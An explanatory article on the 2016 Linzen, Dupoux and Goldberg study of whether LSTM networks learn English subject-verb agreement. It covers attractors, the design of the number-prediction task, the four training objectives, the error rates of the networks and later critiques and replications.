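# Do LSTMs learn subject-verb agreement? The 2016 study by Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg and the tests that followed

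## What is number agreement, and why is it a test of syntax?

In English, a present-tense verb has one form for a singular subject and another for a plural one, as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". Linguists call this number agreement. The rule depends on how words group into phrases, not on their position in the sentence, so researchers use it to test whether a neural network trained on text has learned any grammar.

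Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg introduced an influential test of this kind in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). They asked whether a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and has no built-in grammar, can learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They mostly studied LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of recurrent network then widely used for language processing. The networks did well when trained directly on the verb's number. A network trained only to predict the next word did much worse, and the researchers concluded that next-word prediction alone does not teach the rule. Others disputed that conclusion, and researchers have since applied the test to translation systems, other languages and transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models.

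### The rule and its vocabulary

In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject phrase is "the keys to the cabinet". Its head, the noun that the rest of the phrase describes, is "keys", and the verb agrees with the head. Linzen and colleagues use "the subject" as shorthand for the head, so they would call "keys" the subject of this sentence.

"Cabinet" is an intervening noun, a noun between the subject and its verb. It is also an attractor, because its number is the opposite of the subject's. In "alluvial soils carried in the floodwaters add nutrients", the noun "floodwaters" intervenes but is not an attractor, since it is plural like "soils". Distance is the number of words between subject and verb. It is three in the cabinet sentence ("to", "the", "cabinet") and four in the soils sentence.

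A longer sentence can have several nouns between the subject and the verb, only some of which are attractors. "The roses in the vase by the door are red" has two attractors, "vase" and "door". If "chairs" replaces "door", only "vase" is an attractor, and the plural "chairs" may cancel its effect. Linzen and colleagues use the term "homogeneous intervention" for cases like the first, where all the intervening nouns have the same number.

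English has few verb forms that can be used to test agreement. The psychologists Bock and Miller point out in *Broken Agreement* (1991) that every verb except "be" marks number only in the third person of the present tense ("the boy runs", "the boys run"). Some nouns are also hard to classify as singular or plural. "Salmon" has the same form for both, and "committee" can take a plural verb in British English. A speaker or network that produces the wrong verb may therefore have picked the right noun but misjudged its number.

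### Why word order is not enough

According to Bock and Miller, the verb agrees with the highest noun phrase that immediately precedes it in the same clause. "Highest" refers to position in the tree that linguists draw for a sentence. The sentence divides into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and the noun phrase may contain smaller phrases with nouns of their own. "The keys to the cabinet" connects directly to the top of the tree, while "the cabinet" is lower, inside "to the cabinet". The tree shows which noun phrase is the subject, but a network that receives only a string of words must either work out the grouping or rely on a shortcut.

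One obvious shortcut is to make the verb agree with the nearest noun before it. The table shows the results for some examples, most of them from Linzen and colleagues.

| Words before the verb | Attractors | Distance | Correct verb | Verb by nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | 0 | 0 | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | 1 | 3 | are | is (wrong) |
| Alluvial soils carried in the floodwaters | 0 | 4 | add | add |
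| The roses in the vase by the door | 2 | 6 | are | is (wrong) |
| The roses in the vase by the chairs | 1 | 6 | are | are |
| The ratio of men who survive to the women and children who survive | 3 | 11 | is | are (wrong) |

The shortcut works when the nearest noun has the same number as the subject, as "chairs" does, and fails when that noun is an attractor. Many sentences are short and put the verb right beside its subject, so a model could use this shortcut and still perform well on ordinary text.

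A rule that makes the verb agree with the first noun would fail on some sentences, although it would get every row of the table right. The fragments "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy" have the same nouns in the same order and differ only in one function word. But the next verb agrees with "toys" after the first fragment ("are broken") and with "boy" after the second ("likes"), so no rule that looks only at the sequence of nouns can handle both.

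Another shortcut is a fixed window. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. With a four-word window, it could in principle choose "are" in the cabinet sentence, because the window contains "keys to the cabinet". But if the cabinet is described as "the old wooden cabinet", those four words fill the window and the subject falls outside it. A wider window would handle this sentence but not every sentence, because English sets no limit on how many words can stand between subject and verb. The sentence about the ratio already needs twelve words of context. A window wide enough to hold the subject also holds the attractors, so the model still has to distinguish the subject from them.

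People make agreement errors too, and the word "attractor" comes from the study of their mistakes. Grammarians had long used "attraction" for slips such as "the time for fun and games are over". In Bock and Miller's first laboratory experiment on these errors, 40 students heard sentence beginnings such as "the key to the cabinets", repeated them aloud and completed them as fast as they could. Out of 1,280 responses, 63 contained an agreement error. In 57 of those, the noun near the verb differed in number from the subject, usually a plural noun after a singular subject. Lengthening the phrase in between, to "the key to the ornate Victorian cabinets", had no reliable effect. This is a good reason for a test of networks to separate the effect of a mismatched noun from the effect of distance.

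### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network has no fixed window. It carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each word to the next. The simplest version comes from the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who described it in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). At each step the network combines the vector for the current word, xₜ, with its own previous hidden state, hₜ₋₁. A common way to write this is

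hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where training sets the weights W, U and b, and the function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. In principle the hidden state can hold a trace of any earlier word. In practice such networks learn long dependencies poorly. Training works by sending an error signal back through the steps, and the signal tends to fade before it reaches the word that mattered.

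Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 to deal with this. It adds a second vector, the cell state cₜ, which passes from step to step with little interference, and gates that regulate access to it. Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, describe the division of labour: input and output gates control what enters and leaves the cell, and a forget gate clears the contents once they are no longer useful. In the now usual form the equations are:

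- Forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
- Input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
- Output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
- Candidate content: gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)
- New cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- New hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The function σ gives a number between 0 (gate shut) and 1 (gate open), and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The important line is the fifth, which sets the new memory to the old memory times the forget gate, plus the new content times the input gate.

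Suppose that one cell stores number, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. These made-up gate values would carry "plural" across the phrase:

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1.00 |
| to | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| the | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| cabinet | 0.99 | 0 | −1 | 0.97 |

When the verb is due, the output gate opens and the positive value makes "are" more likely. After the eleven words of the ratio sentence, a forget gate of 0.99 would leave about 0.90 of the signal, while a gate of 0.7 would leave about 0.02.

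So distance need not be hard for an LSTM. The difficult step is the last row, where the input gate must stay shut for "cabinet", although the same noun at the start of a sentence would have to open it. If the gate opened halfway on every intervening noun, "cabinet" would pull the cell down to 0.47, and the two attractors in the sentence about the roses would push it just below zero, giving the wrong verb. To keep the gate shut at the right moments, the network needs something in its hidden state that marks the current noun as part of a modifier. That is information about syntax, or a workable stand-in for it. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, later found something close to this in a trained network. Two units largely handled long-distance number, and other units that tracked sentence structure partly controlled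 them.

### Language models and perplexity

A language model assigns probabilities to words given their context, usually the words that come before. In a recurrent language model, a final layer turns the hidden state into one score for each word in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. After "the keys to the cabinet", the model might give "are" a probability of 0.03 and "is" 0.05, with the rest spread over thousands of other words. Although the model has been given no explicit information about subjects or plurals, comparing the two probabilities shows which form it favours, here the incorrect "is".

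The usual measure of a language model's quality is perplexity. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

which is the inverse of the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the words that actually came. A model that gave every word a probability of 1/100 would have a perplexity of 100, as if it were choosing blindly among 100 words each time. Lower is better.

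Perplexity is a poor measure of agreement. Suppose two models differ only on one difficult verb in a text of 1,000 words, to which the better model gives a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.01. If the better model has a perplexity of 100, the worse one has a perplexity of about 100.2. Linzen and colleagues made the general point that most sentences are grammatically simple, so a model can do well on a random sample with flawed heuristics that fail on harder cases. They therefore picked out the harder cases and scored them separately.

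### What earlier experiments had shown

Elman had already tested a recurrent network on agreement. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), he trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from a miniature language. The language had 23 vocabulary items and a grammar that allowed relative clauses inside relative clauses, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". Each word was an arbitrary vector, so the input did not mark "boy" and "boys" as related or as nouns.

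After "boys who Mary chases", the network correctly expected a verb to agree with "boys", despite the singular noun and singular verb in between. Elman also reduced the activity of the 70 hidden units to its main directions of variation and found one that separated singular from plural main subjects. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and its plural counterpart, activity along this direction stayed different through the relative clause and converged at the main verb, where the subject's number stopped mattering.

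Elman's network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start. It succeeded only after he trained it in four phases, first on simple sentences alone and then with relative clauses in 25, 50 and 75 percent of them. Its internal representation also degraded after about three levels of embedding. The degradation was worst when one clause sat in the middle of another, where agreement depends on keeping the levels apart. Linzen and colleagues note that later researchers questioned some of Elman's conclusions.

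The early evidence on LSTMs came from strings of symbols. In 2001 Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained them on three artificial languages. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018) describes the languages. The simplest, aⁿbⁿ, is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. Another, aⁿbᵐBᵐAⁿ, nests one matched pair inside another, and aⁿbⁿcⁿ requires three equal runs. The network read one symbol at a time and predicted which symbols could come next. In aⁿbⁿ, a network can predict everything after the first b only if it has counted the a's. According to Linzen and colleagues, LSTMs trained on values of n from 1 to 10 handled values as high as 1,000, while simple recurrent networks struggled with the language. Gers and Schmidhuber inspected the cells and gates and found that the network counted up and down.

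That takes impressive memory, but it is weak evidence about syntax. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018) says that aⁿbⁿ may be the "simplest" language of its class, and a single counter is enough to solve it. The counting is also less exact than early results suggested. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten single-cell LSTMs on strings of matched brackets up to 50 symbols long. All ten were at least 99.8 percent accurate on strings of 52 to 100 symbols, but none processed a single 1,000-symbol string without a mistake. On average, the first mistake came around symbol 917. A likely cause is that training seldom pushes the gates all the way to 0 or 1, and a forget gate slightly below 1 makes the count decay. This decay would matter much less for agreement, because the network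 has to preserve one of two values over a dozen words or so, not an exact total over hundreds.

By 2016, recurrent networks could track agreement in a language of 23 items and match brackets or letters over long spans. In both cases the researchers had written the grammar and could supply as many examples of each construction as they liked. Natural text has a vocabulary of thousands of words, relatively few sentences in which a shortcut gives the wrong verb, and no labels to show which noun is the subject. It was still an open question whether an LSTM could learn the agreement rule from such text.

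## How did the 2016 study test the networks?

Linzen and colleagues turned ordinary text into fill-in-the-blank problems, a task they call number prediction. A network reads a sentence up to the word before a present-tense verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. For "the keys to the cabinet", the right answer is "plural".

### Building the problems

The researchers searched Wikipedia sentences of fewer than 50 words for present-tense verbs. Each problem consisted of the words before one of these verbs, and the answer was whether the verb was singular or plural. If a sentence had several verbs with subjects, they picked one at random. This gave them about 1.35 million problems. They trained the network on about 121,500 (9 percent), used 13,500 (1 percent) as a validation set to decide when to stop training, and kept the remaining 1.21 million (90 percent) for the test.

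A program can build a problem like this without identifying the subject. The writer has already made the verb agree, so the program only has to find the verb and tell "writes" from "write". If the verb is "are", the answer is "plural", whether the subject is "keys" or something else. Examples therefore take almost no work to produce, but the training data don't mark which noun the verb agrees with. If a Wikipedia editor got the agreement wrong, the wrong number was recorded as the correct answer.

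The researchers did need to identify the subject when they sorted the test problems by difficulty. They ran an automatic parser, a program that works out the grammatical links between words, over the test sentences and used its output to measure the distance between subject and verb and to count the attractors. Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, stress that this information plays no part in training for number prediction. A parsing mistake could put a problem in the wrong difficulty group without changing its correct answer.

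The network had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, all in lower case. The researchers replaced every rarer word with a tag for its part of speech, such as NN for a singular noun or NNS for a plural one. For example, if "alluvial" and "floodwaters" were too rare, the input would be "JJ soils carried in the NNS", where JJ stands for an adjective. Tags replaced 9.6 percent of all words and 7.1 percent of subjects.

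### The network and the noun-only baselines

Each word in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a vector of 50 numbers that the network adjusts during training. The network has no access to spelling, so it cannot use the final "s" to recognise a plural. At the start of training, the embeddings of "key" and "keys" are no more alike than those of "key" and "river". The network has to learn whether each noun is singular or plural from the verbs that follow.

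An LSTM with 50 hidden units reads the embeddings in order. A logistic regression classifier then turns the hidden state after the last word, h, into a probability:

P(plural) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets w and b together with the LSTM's weights and the embeddings. The network is tiny, with 20,200 adjustable numbers in the LSTM and about half a million more in the embeddings. Within the LSTM, each of the three gates and the candidate content has two 50 × 50 weight matrices and 50 biases.

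The researchers trained this network 20 times from different random starting weights and averaged the results. They trained their language model, which took longer, only once, so there is no way to tell how much a second run would have differed.

For comparison, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg trained the same kind of network on nouns alone. For "the keys to the cabinet", this noun-only baseline received just "keys cabinet". One version received only common nouns, so it got no input from subjects such as "she" or "France". Another also received pronouns and proper nouns.

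These baselines show how well a network can do with only the sequence of nouns, without the function words and verbs that show how the nouns are related. "The toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy" both become "toys boy", so a noun-only network must get one of them wrong. If the full network does better on hard problems, the extra words must be helping it. The baselines got about 95 percent of all problems right, so they also set a high standard for overall accuracy.

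### Four training objectives

Number prediction helps the network a lot, because the researchers identify the verb's position and train the network only to predict the verb's number. To see how much this help mattered, they also trained networks on three other objectives. The table shows all four applied to "The keys to the cabinet are here".

| Objective | What the network reads | What training supplies | Test question |
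|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The keys to the cabinet | "plural" | Singular or plural? |
| Verb inflection | The keys to the cabinet, plus the verb form "is" | "plural" | Singular or plural? |
| Grammaticality judgment | The keys to the cabinet are here | "grammatical" | Grammatical or not? |
| Language modelling | The keys to the cabinet | the next word, "are" | Is "are" more probable than "is"? |

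In verb inflection, the network also receives the singular form of the upcoming verb. Because this form is always singular, it doesn't reveal whether the correct form is singular or plural, but the verb's meaning can help. In "people from the capital often eat pizza", only people are likely to eat, so a network could choose "eat" over "eats" without working out the structure of the sentence. Linzen and colleagues compare this objective to speaking, where a person has often chosen a verb before choosing its form.

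For the grammaticality judgment task, the researchers switched the verb between singular and plural in half of the training sentences, producing examples such as "the keys to the cabinet is here". The network read the whole sentence and received one label at the end, so it had to learn that the verb was the word to check. Linguists often ask people for such judgments, although people rarely learn a language from sentences marked as wrong.

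A language model receives no grammatical labels. As it reads the example sentence, it predicts seven words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000 items instead of two. Only one of those predictions, "are", depends on agreement. Linzen and colleagues expected it to do worse than the other networks because it had to use much of its capacity for everything else that helps predict a word.

### Comparing two probabilities

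A language model does not answer "singular" or "plural", so the researchers needed another way to score it. They took the verb that appeared in the original sentence and compared the probabilities that the model gave to its two forms. With c standing for the words before the verb, here "the keys to the cabinet", the model passes if

P(are | c) > P(is | c)

The error rate is the share of problems in which the wrong form gets the higher probability. The probabilities in this table are made up to show how the scoring works.

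| Words before the verb | P(are) | P(is) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | 0.080 | 0.010 | correct |
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.030 | 0.028 | correct |
| The keys to the cabinet by the door | 0.020 | 0.031 | error |

The error rate here is one in three. The middle row, where the correct verb is only slightly more probable than the wrong one, counts as much as the row above it, where the difference is large. Some other word, such as "in", may be more probable than either verb, but this doesn't affect the error rate.

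The score uses only the words before the verb. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, compare the probabilities of two whole sentences, which can give a different result. Suppose a model gives "is" 0.04 and "are" 0.03 after "the keys to the cabinet", but gives the next word, "duplicates", 0.001 after "is" and 0.002 after "are". Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.00004 for the sentence with "is" and 0.00006 for the one with "are", so the model fails if only the verb is scored but passes if the whole sentence is. Jia (2019) gives a reason for each method in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, a Stanford blog post with the same title as the paper it discusses. Scoring whole sentences allows a fair comparison with a parser, which can look at every word. Scoring only the verb matches how a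 model writes from left to right, since it has to choose the verb before it knows what follows.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Very few of the test problems are hard. The paper that Jia discusses, by Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), counts the test problems by number of attractors. These counts include only problems in which every intervening noun is an attractor. The last column of the table shows the 95 percent margin of error for each group, assuming a network gets 17.6 percent of the group's problems wrong.

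| Attractors | Test problems | Share | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,146,330 | 94.7% | ±0.1 |
| 1 | 52,599 | 4.3% | ±0.3 |
| 2 | 9,380 | 0.77% | ±0.8 |
| 3 | 2,051 | 0.17% | ±1.6 |
| 4 | 561 | 0.05% | ±3.2 |
| 5 | 159 | 0.01% | ±5.9 |

The rule "agree with the nearest noun" gets every problem in the first row right and all the others wrong, but it would still score about 94.7 percent. A network that handled one attractor perfectly but failed whenever there were two or more would score 99.0 percent, because only 12,151 of the 1,211,080 problems have that many. Another network could get almost the same score by missing one in every hundred of the easy problems, so the overall score doesn't distinguish a serious gap in grammar from occasional errors.

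The figure of 17.6 percent is the error rate of their number prediction network on problems with four attractors. The usual formula for the margin gives

1.96 × √(0.176 × 0.824 / 561) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 percentage points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 14.4 and 20.8 percent. That is precise enough to rule out guessing. It covers only the luck of which sentences were in the test, however, and not parsing mistakes, which could matter in a group this small.

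The researchers also tested on an unusually large share of the data, 90 percent, because hard problems were scarce. If they had tested on only 10 percent, they would have had about 62 problems with four attractors and a margin of error of more than 9 percentage points. The drawback was a small training set. Using about 24 million examples, Bernardy and Lappin found that an LSTM improved significantly when they raised the share used for training from 10 to 50 percent.

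The totals in the released data differ from those in the 2016 paper. A student project, *A Replication Study to Assess the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, counts 1,577,211 problems, 141,949 of them for training.

### Real sentences or constructed ones

The researchers took more than a million test problems from Wikipedia, which gave them the variety of real prose, but they could not control what else varied along with the attractors. In a sentence such as "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network may get the verb right because it has learned that barking goes with dogs rather than neighbourhoods. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues give this example in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), and object that the 2016 test could not separate knowledge of syntax from knowledge of which words go together. A network could also use position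 as a clue, since the subject is often the first noun in the sentence.

Marvin and Linzen add that parsers make more mistakes on complicated sentences, which matter most here. They instead generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates. For "the farmer near the parents smiles", they made all four combinations of singular and plural nouns, so that neither noun's number predicted the other's. They also chose nouns and verbs that fit together reasonably well in every combination. However, the sentences are artificial and cover only the constructions that have a template.

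Gulordava and colleagues took real sentences from a treebank, a collection of text with grammatical annotations, and replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical form, so that the structure remained but the meaning no longer helped. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They made nine of these nonce versions of each sentence. However, their strict selection left only 41 original English sentences, so an accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points. Linzen and colleagues had far more hard sentences, even in the small group with four attractors.

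### Tags that reveal number

The part-of-speech tags look like a more direct weakness, because the tag NNS marks a noun as plural. For about one subject in fourteen, the network did not have to learn the noun's number. It still had to work out which noun was the subject, and the tags also gave the number of rare attractors. The tags therefore helped the network more with vocabulary than with syntax.

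Bernardy and Lappin trained networks with vocabularies of 100, 10,000 and 100,000 words and replaced all other words with such tags. They expected the tags to make agreement easier to learn by removing distracting detail, but accuracy was consistently lower with 100 words, when the input was mostly tags, and the LSTM generally did best with 100,000. The tags are therefore unlikely to explain the good results of the 2016 number prediction network. The finding also fits the suspicion that networks use the meanings of words, which tags remove. Gulordava and colleagues avoided the issue by replacing all rare words with the same "unknown" symbol, which does not reveal number, and testing only sentences in which every word up to the verb was in the vocabulary.

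### One verb or all verbs

A language model assigns probabilities to many verbs, but the 2016 score uses only one of them. Linzen and colleagues considered comparing the total probability of all plural verbs with that of all singular verbs, but decided against it because many English words can be either a noun or a verb. After "the officer", for instance, a model might give some probability to "experience" as a noun, as in "the officer experience is overwhelming". Summing would add that probability to the total for plural verbs.

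Bernardy and Lappin tried both methods on their own language model. When they added up all the verbs, the model did about as well as the one from 2016. When they compared the two forms of the verb that actually occurred, it did far better. The model had a vocabulary of only 100 words plus tags, with just four verbs, so knowing the verb gave it little extra information. The choice of score can evidently make a large difference. But Linzen and colleagues had also compared the two forms of the verb that occurred, so their scoring is not an obvious explanation for their language model's poor performance.

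Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, argue that there are two things to measure, whether a model can inflect any verb correctly and whether the verbs it is likely to produce are correct. Their example has only two verbs, "be" and "exist". Suppose that after "the keys to the cabinet" a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "are", 0.1 to "is", 0.1 to "exist" and 0.2 to "exists". The model scores 1 on a test that uses only "be". It scores 0.5 if both verbs count equally, because "exists" is more probable than "exist". Weighting by probability gives 0.7, the chance that the model would produce a correct form.

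They applied all three scores to several transformers, using templates and up to 1,265 verbs. On sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, the language model GPT-2 scored 0.96 with the few verbs that came with the templates. Its score fell to 0.76 when every verb counted equally and to 0.84 when verbs were weighted by probability. The models tended to do worst on verbs to which they gave a low probability in the context.

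The 2016 score falls somewhere in between. It covers many verbs, but each is the one the writer chose for that sentence, so it usually suits the context. A low error rate would show that a model handles verbs where they naturally occur, but the model could still fail on a verb that is grammatical and unexpected. Marvin and Linzen noticed this kind of unevenness in their recurrent networks, which inflected "be" correctly more often than "swim".

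## What did the 2016 study find about distance, attractors and training?

The network trained on number prediction got 0.83 percent of the test problems wrong, about 10,000 out of 1.21 million. The noun-only baselines got 4.2 percent wrong with common nouns alone and 4.5 percent with all nouns. Access to the other words therefore prevented about four in five of the baselines' errors. Most of the problems are easy, so Linzen and colleagues then looked separately at what could make them hard.

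### Distance

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg first looked at sentences with no noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the dogs that barked so loudly and so often". The error rate hardly rose as the distance grew to 15 words, and very few sentences had longer gaps. Distances of zero or one were the most common, so the network extended the rule to distances it rarely saw in training. An LSTM is well suited to this because these sentences contain no other noun that could overwrite the number in its memory.

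Distance seemed to matter in a sentence that the researchers wrote themselves. They first tested 40 short fragments like "the toys of the boy" and 40 like "the toys that the boy", covering every combination of singular and plural nouns. The network got all 40 fragments with "of" right and 37 of the 40 with "that", where the next verb agrees with "boy". They then tried "the houses that the man from the office across the street", which needs a singular verb to agree with "man". The network correctly predicted a singular verb at "man" but drifted back to plural over the next six words, even though "office" and "street" are both singular. When "of" replaced "that", making the verb agree with "houses", the network correctly predicted a plural. This is only one sentence, but it suggests that the network could keep track of a noun's number for longer than it could keep track of being inside a relative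 clause.

### Attractors

A noun between the subject and the verb caused few extra errors if it had the same number as the subject. Errors were several times as common when the last noun between them was an attractor, meaning a noun with the opposite number from the subject.

| Last noun between subject and verb | Errors, singular subject | Errors, plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.0% |
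| Same number as the subject | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Attractor | 6.5% | 5.4% |

An attractor raised the error rate about ninefold for singular subjects and fourfold for plural ones, compared with a noun of the same number as the subject. Without an attractor, the network did worse on plural subjects, probably because singular was the safer guess, since 68 percent of subjects in this corpus are singular.

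An error rate of 6.5 percent is still low for such sentences. Always matching the verb to the nearest noun would get all of them wrong, and random guessing would get half wrong. The noun-only baselines did only a little better than guessing, with error rates of 46.4 percent (common nouns) and 40 percent (all nouns).

To find out whether the effect of attractors adds up, the researchers used only problems with homogeneous intervention, so that no noun could offset an attractor. The error rate rose gradually, from 4.1 percent with one attractor to 17.6 percent with four. This is roughly what would happen if each attractor carried its own small risk. If one attractor causes an error 4.1 percent of the time and attractors act independently, the chance that at least one of four will cause an error is

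1 − (1 − 0.041)⁴ ≈ 0.154

or 15.4 percent, which is within the margin of error of the observed rate. There is no sign of a number of attractors at which the network suddenly breaks down.

The noun-only baselines, by contrast, got up to 84 percent of the problems with four attractors wrong. In a 2020 review, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, Linzen and Baroni point out that attractors made the full network more likely to make errors, but that it made far fewer than it would have if attractors typically misled it. But Kuncoro and colleagues noticed that the subject is also the first noun in about 80 percent of the problems with several attractors, so remembering the first noun would often be enough to choose the right verb form.

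### Relative clauses

The type of phrase that contained the attractor mattered as well. The researchers compared problems with exactly one attractor and no other intervening noun.

| Words between subject and verb | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | The keys to the cabinet | 3.2% |
| Relative clause with a relativizer | The landmarks that this article lists here | 9.9% |
| Relative clause without a relativizer | The landmarks this article lists here | 25% |

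A relativizer is a word such as "that" or "which" that introduces a relative clause. After a preposition such as "to", a network can ignore the next noun, because that noun will not be the subject of the coming verb. It can't ignore "article" in "the landmarks that this article lists", because "article" is the subject of "lists". The network has to predict a singular verb inside the clause and then a plural verb after it, to agree with "landmarks". The singular "lists" also reinforces the wrong number for the second verb, and a rule such as "agree with the most recent subject" wrongly picks "article".

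Without "that", no word marks the start of the clause, so the network has to work out that one has begun from two noun phrases in a row, "the landmarks" and "this article". The error rate of 25 percent is only slightly better than the 32 percent from always answering "singular".

The Wikipedia sentences with and without relativizers were not matched pairs, so the missing word may not explain the whole increase from 9.9 to 25 percent. English generally allows a writer to drop "that" only if it is not the subject of the relative clause. The group with relativizers therefore includes sentences such as "the only championship banners that are currently displayed within the building", where the verb inside the clause agrees with "banners" and so has the same number as the correct main verb. In a clause like "this article lists", the verb agrees with "article" instead.

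Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, used constructed sentences and newly trained number prediction networks to study the difficulty. The networks made many more errors after "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers" than after "the demo tape from the popular rock singers". In the hardest condition, the error rate was 30 percent for networks with 50 hidden units and 24 percent for networks with 1,000. The larger networks showed the same pattern, so the small size of the 2016 network was not the main reason for it.

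Linzen and Leonard suspected that the networks had learned to treat relative clauses as short. They tested this with "the lion that the tigers ate", "the lion that the hungry tigers ate" and "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate". Just before "ate", the correct prediction is a plural verb, to agree with "tigers". The longer the clause, the more often the networks predicted a singular verb, as if the clause had ended and the verb belonged to "lion". After "ate", the next verb should be singular, to agree with "lion", and here the networks made fewer errors when the clause was longer. Both results would follow if the networks stopped treating words as part of the clause after a certain length. This would also explain the error in the sentence about the houses and the man.

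### Results by training objective

All the results so far come from networks trained to predict the verb's number. The next table compares overall error rates for the four training objectives and the two baselines.

| Training | Overall errors |
|---|---|
| Verb inflection | 0.80% |
| Number prediction | 0.83% |
| Grammaticality judgment | 2.5% |
| Number prediction from common nouns only | 4.2% |
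| Number prediction from all nouns only | 4.5% |
| Language modelling | 6.78% |

Knowing the verb lowered the error rate only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80 percent. The difference is statistically significant because the test set is so large, but its small size means that the verb's meaning rarely determined the answer. The grammaticality network made three times as many errors as the number prediction network, but it still clearly beat the noun-only baselines despite its less direct training.

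The language model made eight times as many errors as the number prediction network and also did worse than the baselines. The comparison with the baselines is a little unfair, since they, unlike the language model, were trained directly on verb number.

The gap was much wider on problems with attractors. Kuncoro and colleagues collected the language model's error rates, estimating some from a chart in the 2016 paper. The model got 32.6 percent of the problems wrong with one attractor, about 50 percent with two, 65 percent with three and 70 percent with four. They also list 6.8 percent as its error rate with no attractors, but in the 2016 paper this is the rate for all problems. The rate with no attractors must have been lower, around 5 percent, because the problems with attractors raise the average.

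An error rate of 70 percent is worse than chance. A model that had simply lost track of the subject and guessed would be wrong about half the time, so something must have steered this one towards the wrong answer. Suppose that a model follows the subject in a share s of the problems, follows the attractors in a share a, and guesses at random in the rest. Its error rate e is then

e = a + (1 − s − a)/2

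which rearranges to

a − s = 2e − 1

For the language model with four attractors, 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40, so it followed the attractors 40 percentage points more often than the subject. For the number prediction network, with an error rate of 17.6 percent, the same calculation gives −0.65, a strong preference for the subject. Linzen and colleagues likewise concluded that attractors actively confuse the networks rather than just leaving them to guess. The language model had learned that nouns affect the form of the verb, but not which noun decides it. It was not just copying the nearest noun, because that would have produced an error rate of 100 percent.

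### The Google language model

The small language model had the same 50 hidden units as the other networks but a harder task, so a bigger one might have done better. To check this, the researchers tested a much larger language model, which they called the Google LM. Jozefowicz and colleagues had presented it in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016). It was one of the best language models of its time, with a perplexity of 30.0 on a standard benchmark. It had two LSTM layers with 8,192 units each, a vocabulary of 800,000 words and 1.04 billion parameters, almost 2,000 times as many as the small model. It was trained on about a billion words. It also built its word vectors from characters, so it could use the final "s" in "keys".

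Because each sentence took about five seconds to test, the researchers drew 500 sentences at random for each number of attractors. On the sentences with one attractor, the Google LM had an error rate of 28.5 percent, and the small model had an error rate of 32.6 percent on the same sentences. The margin of error on each figure is about 4 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two language models, but not the gap between either of them and the networks trained directly on agreement.

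Model size seems to have helped more when there were several attractors. Bernardy and Lappin put the Google LM's error rate with four attractors at about 45 percent, compared with roughly 70 percent for the small model. By the formula above, the Google LM followed the subject slightly more often than the attractors, but always answering "singular" would still have been more accurate.

Linzen and colleagues decided that the Google LM's results did not change their conclusions. The model was trained on several hundred times as much text as the number prediction network, so they thought a lack of training data was unlikely to explain its poor results. However, the 28.5 percent figure is open to doubt. When Kuncoro and colleagues reran the model in 2018, also on 500 sentences, it got only 8.0 percent wrong with one attractor, and sampling error can't explain so large a difference.

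### Simpler networks and harder training sentences

The researchers also trained a simple recurrent network of the same size on number prediction to see how much the LSTM's gates contributed. It made about twice as many errors as the LSTM, regardless of the number of attractors. The gates therefore improved accuracy, but a network could learn much of the task without them.

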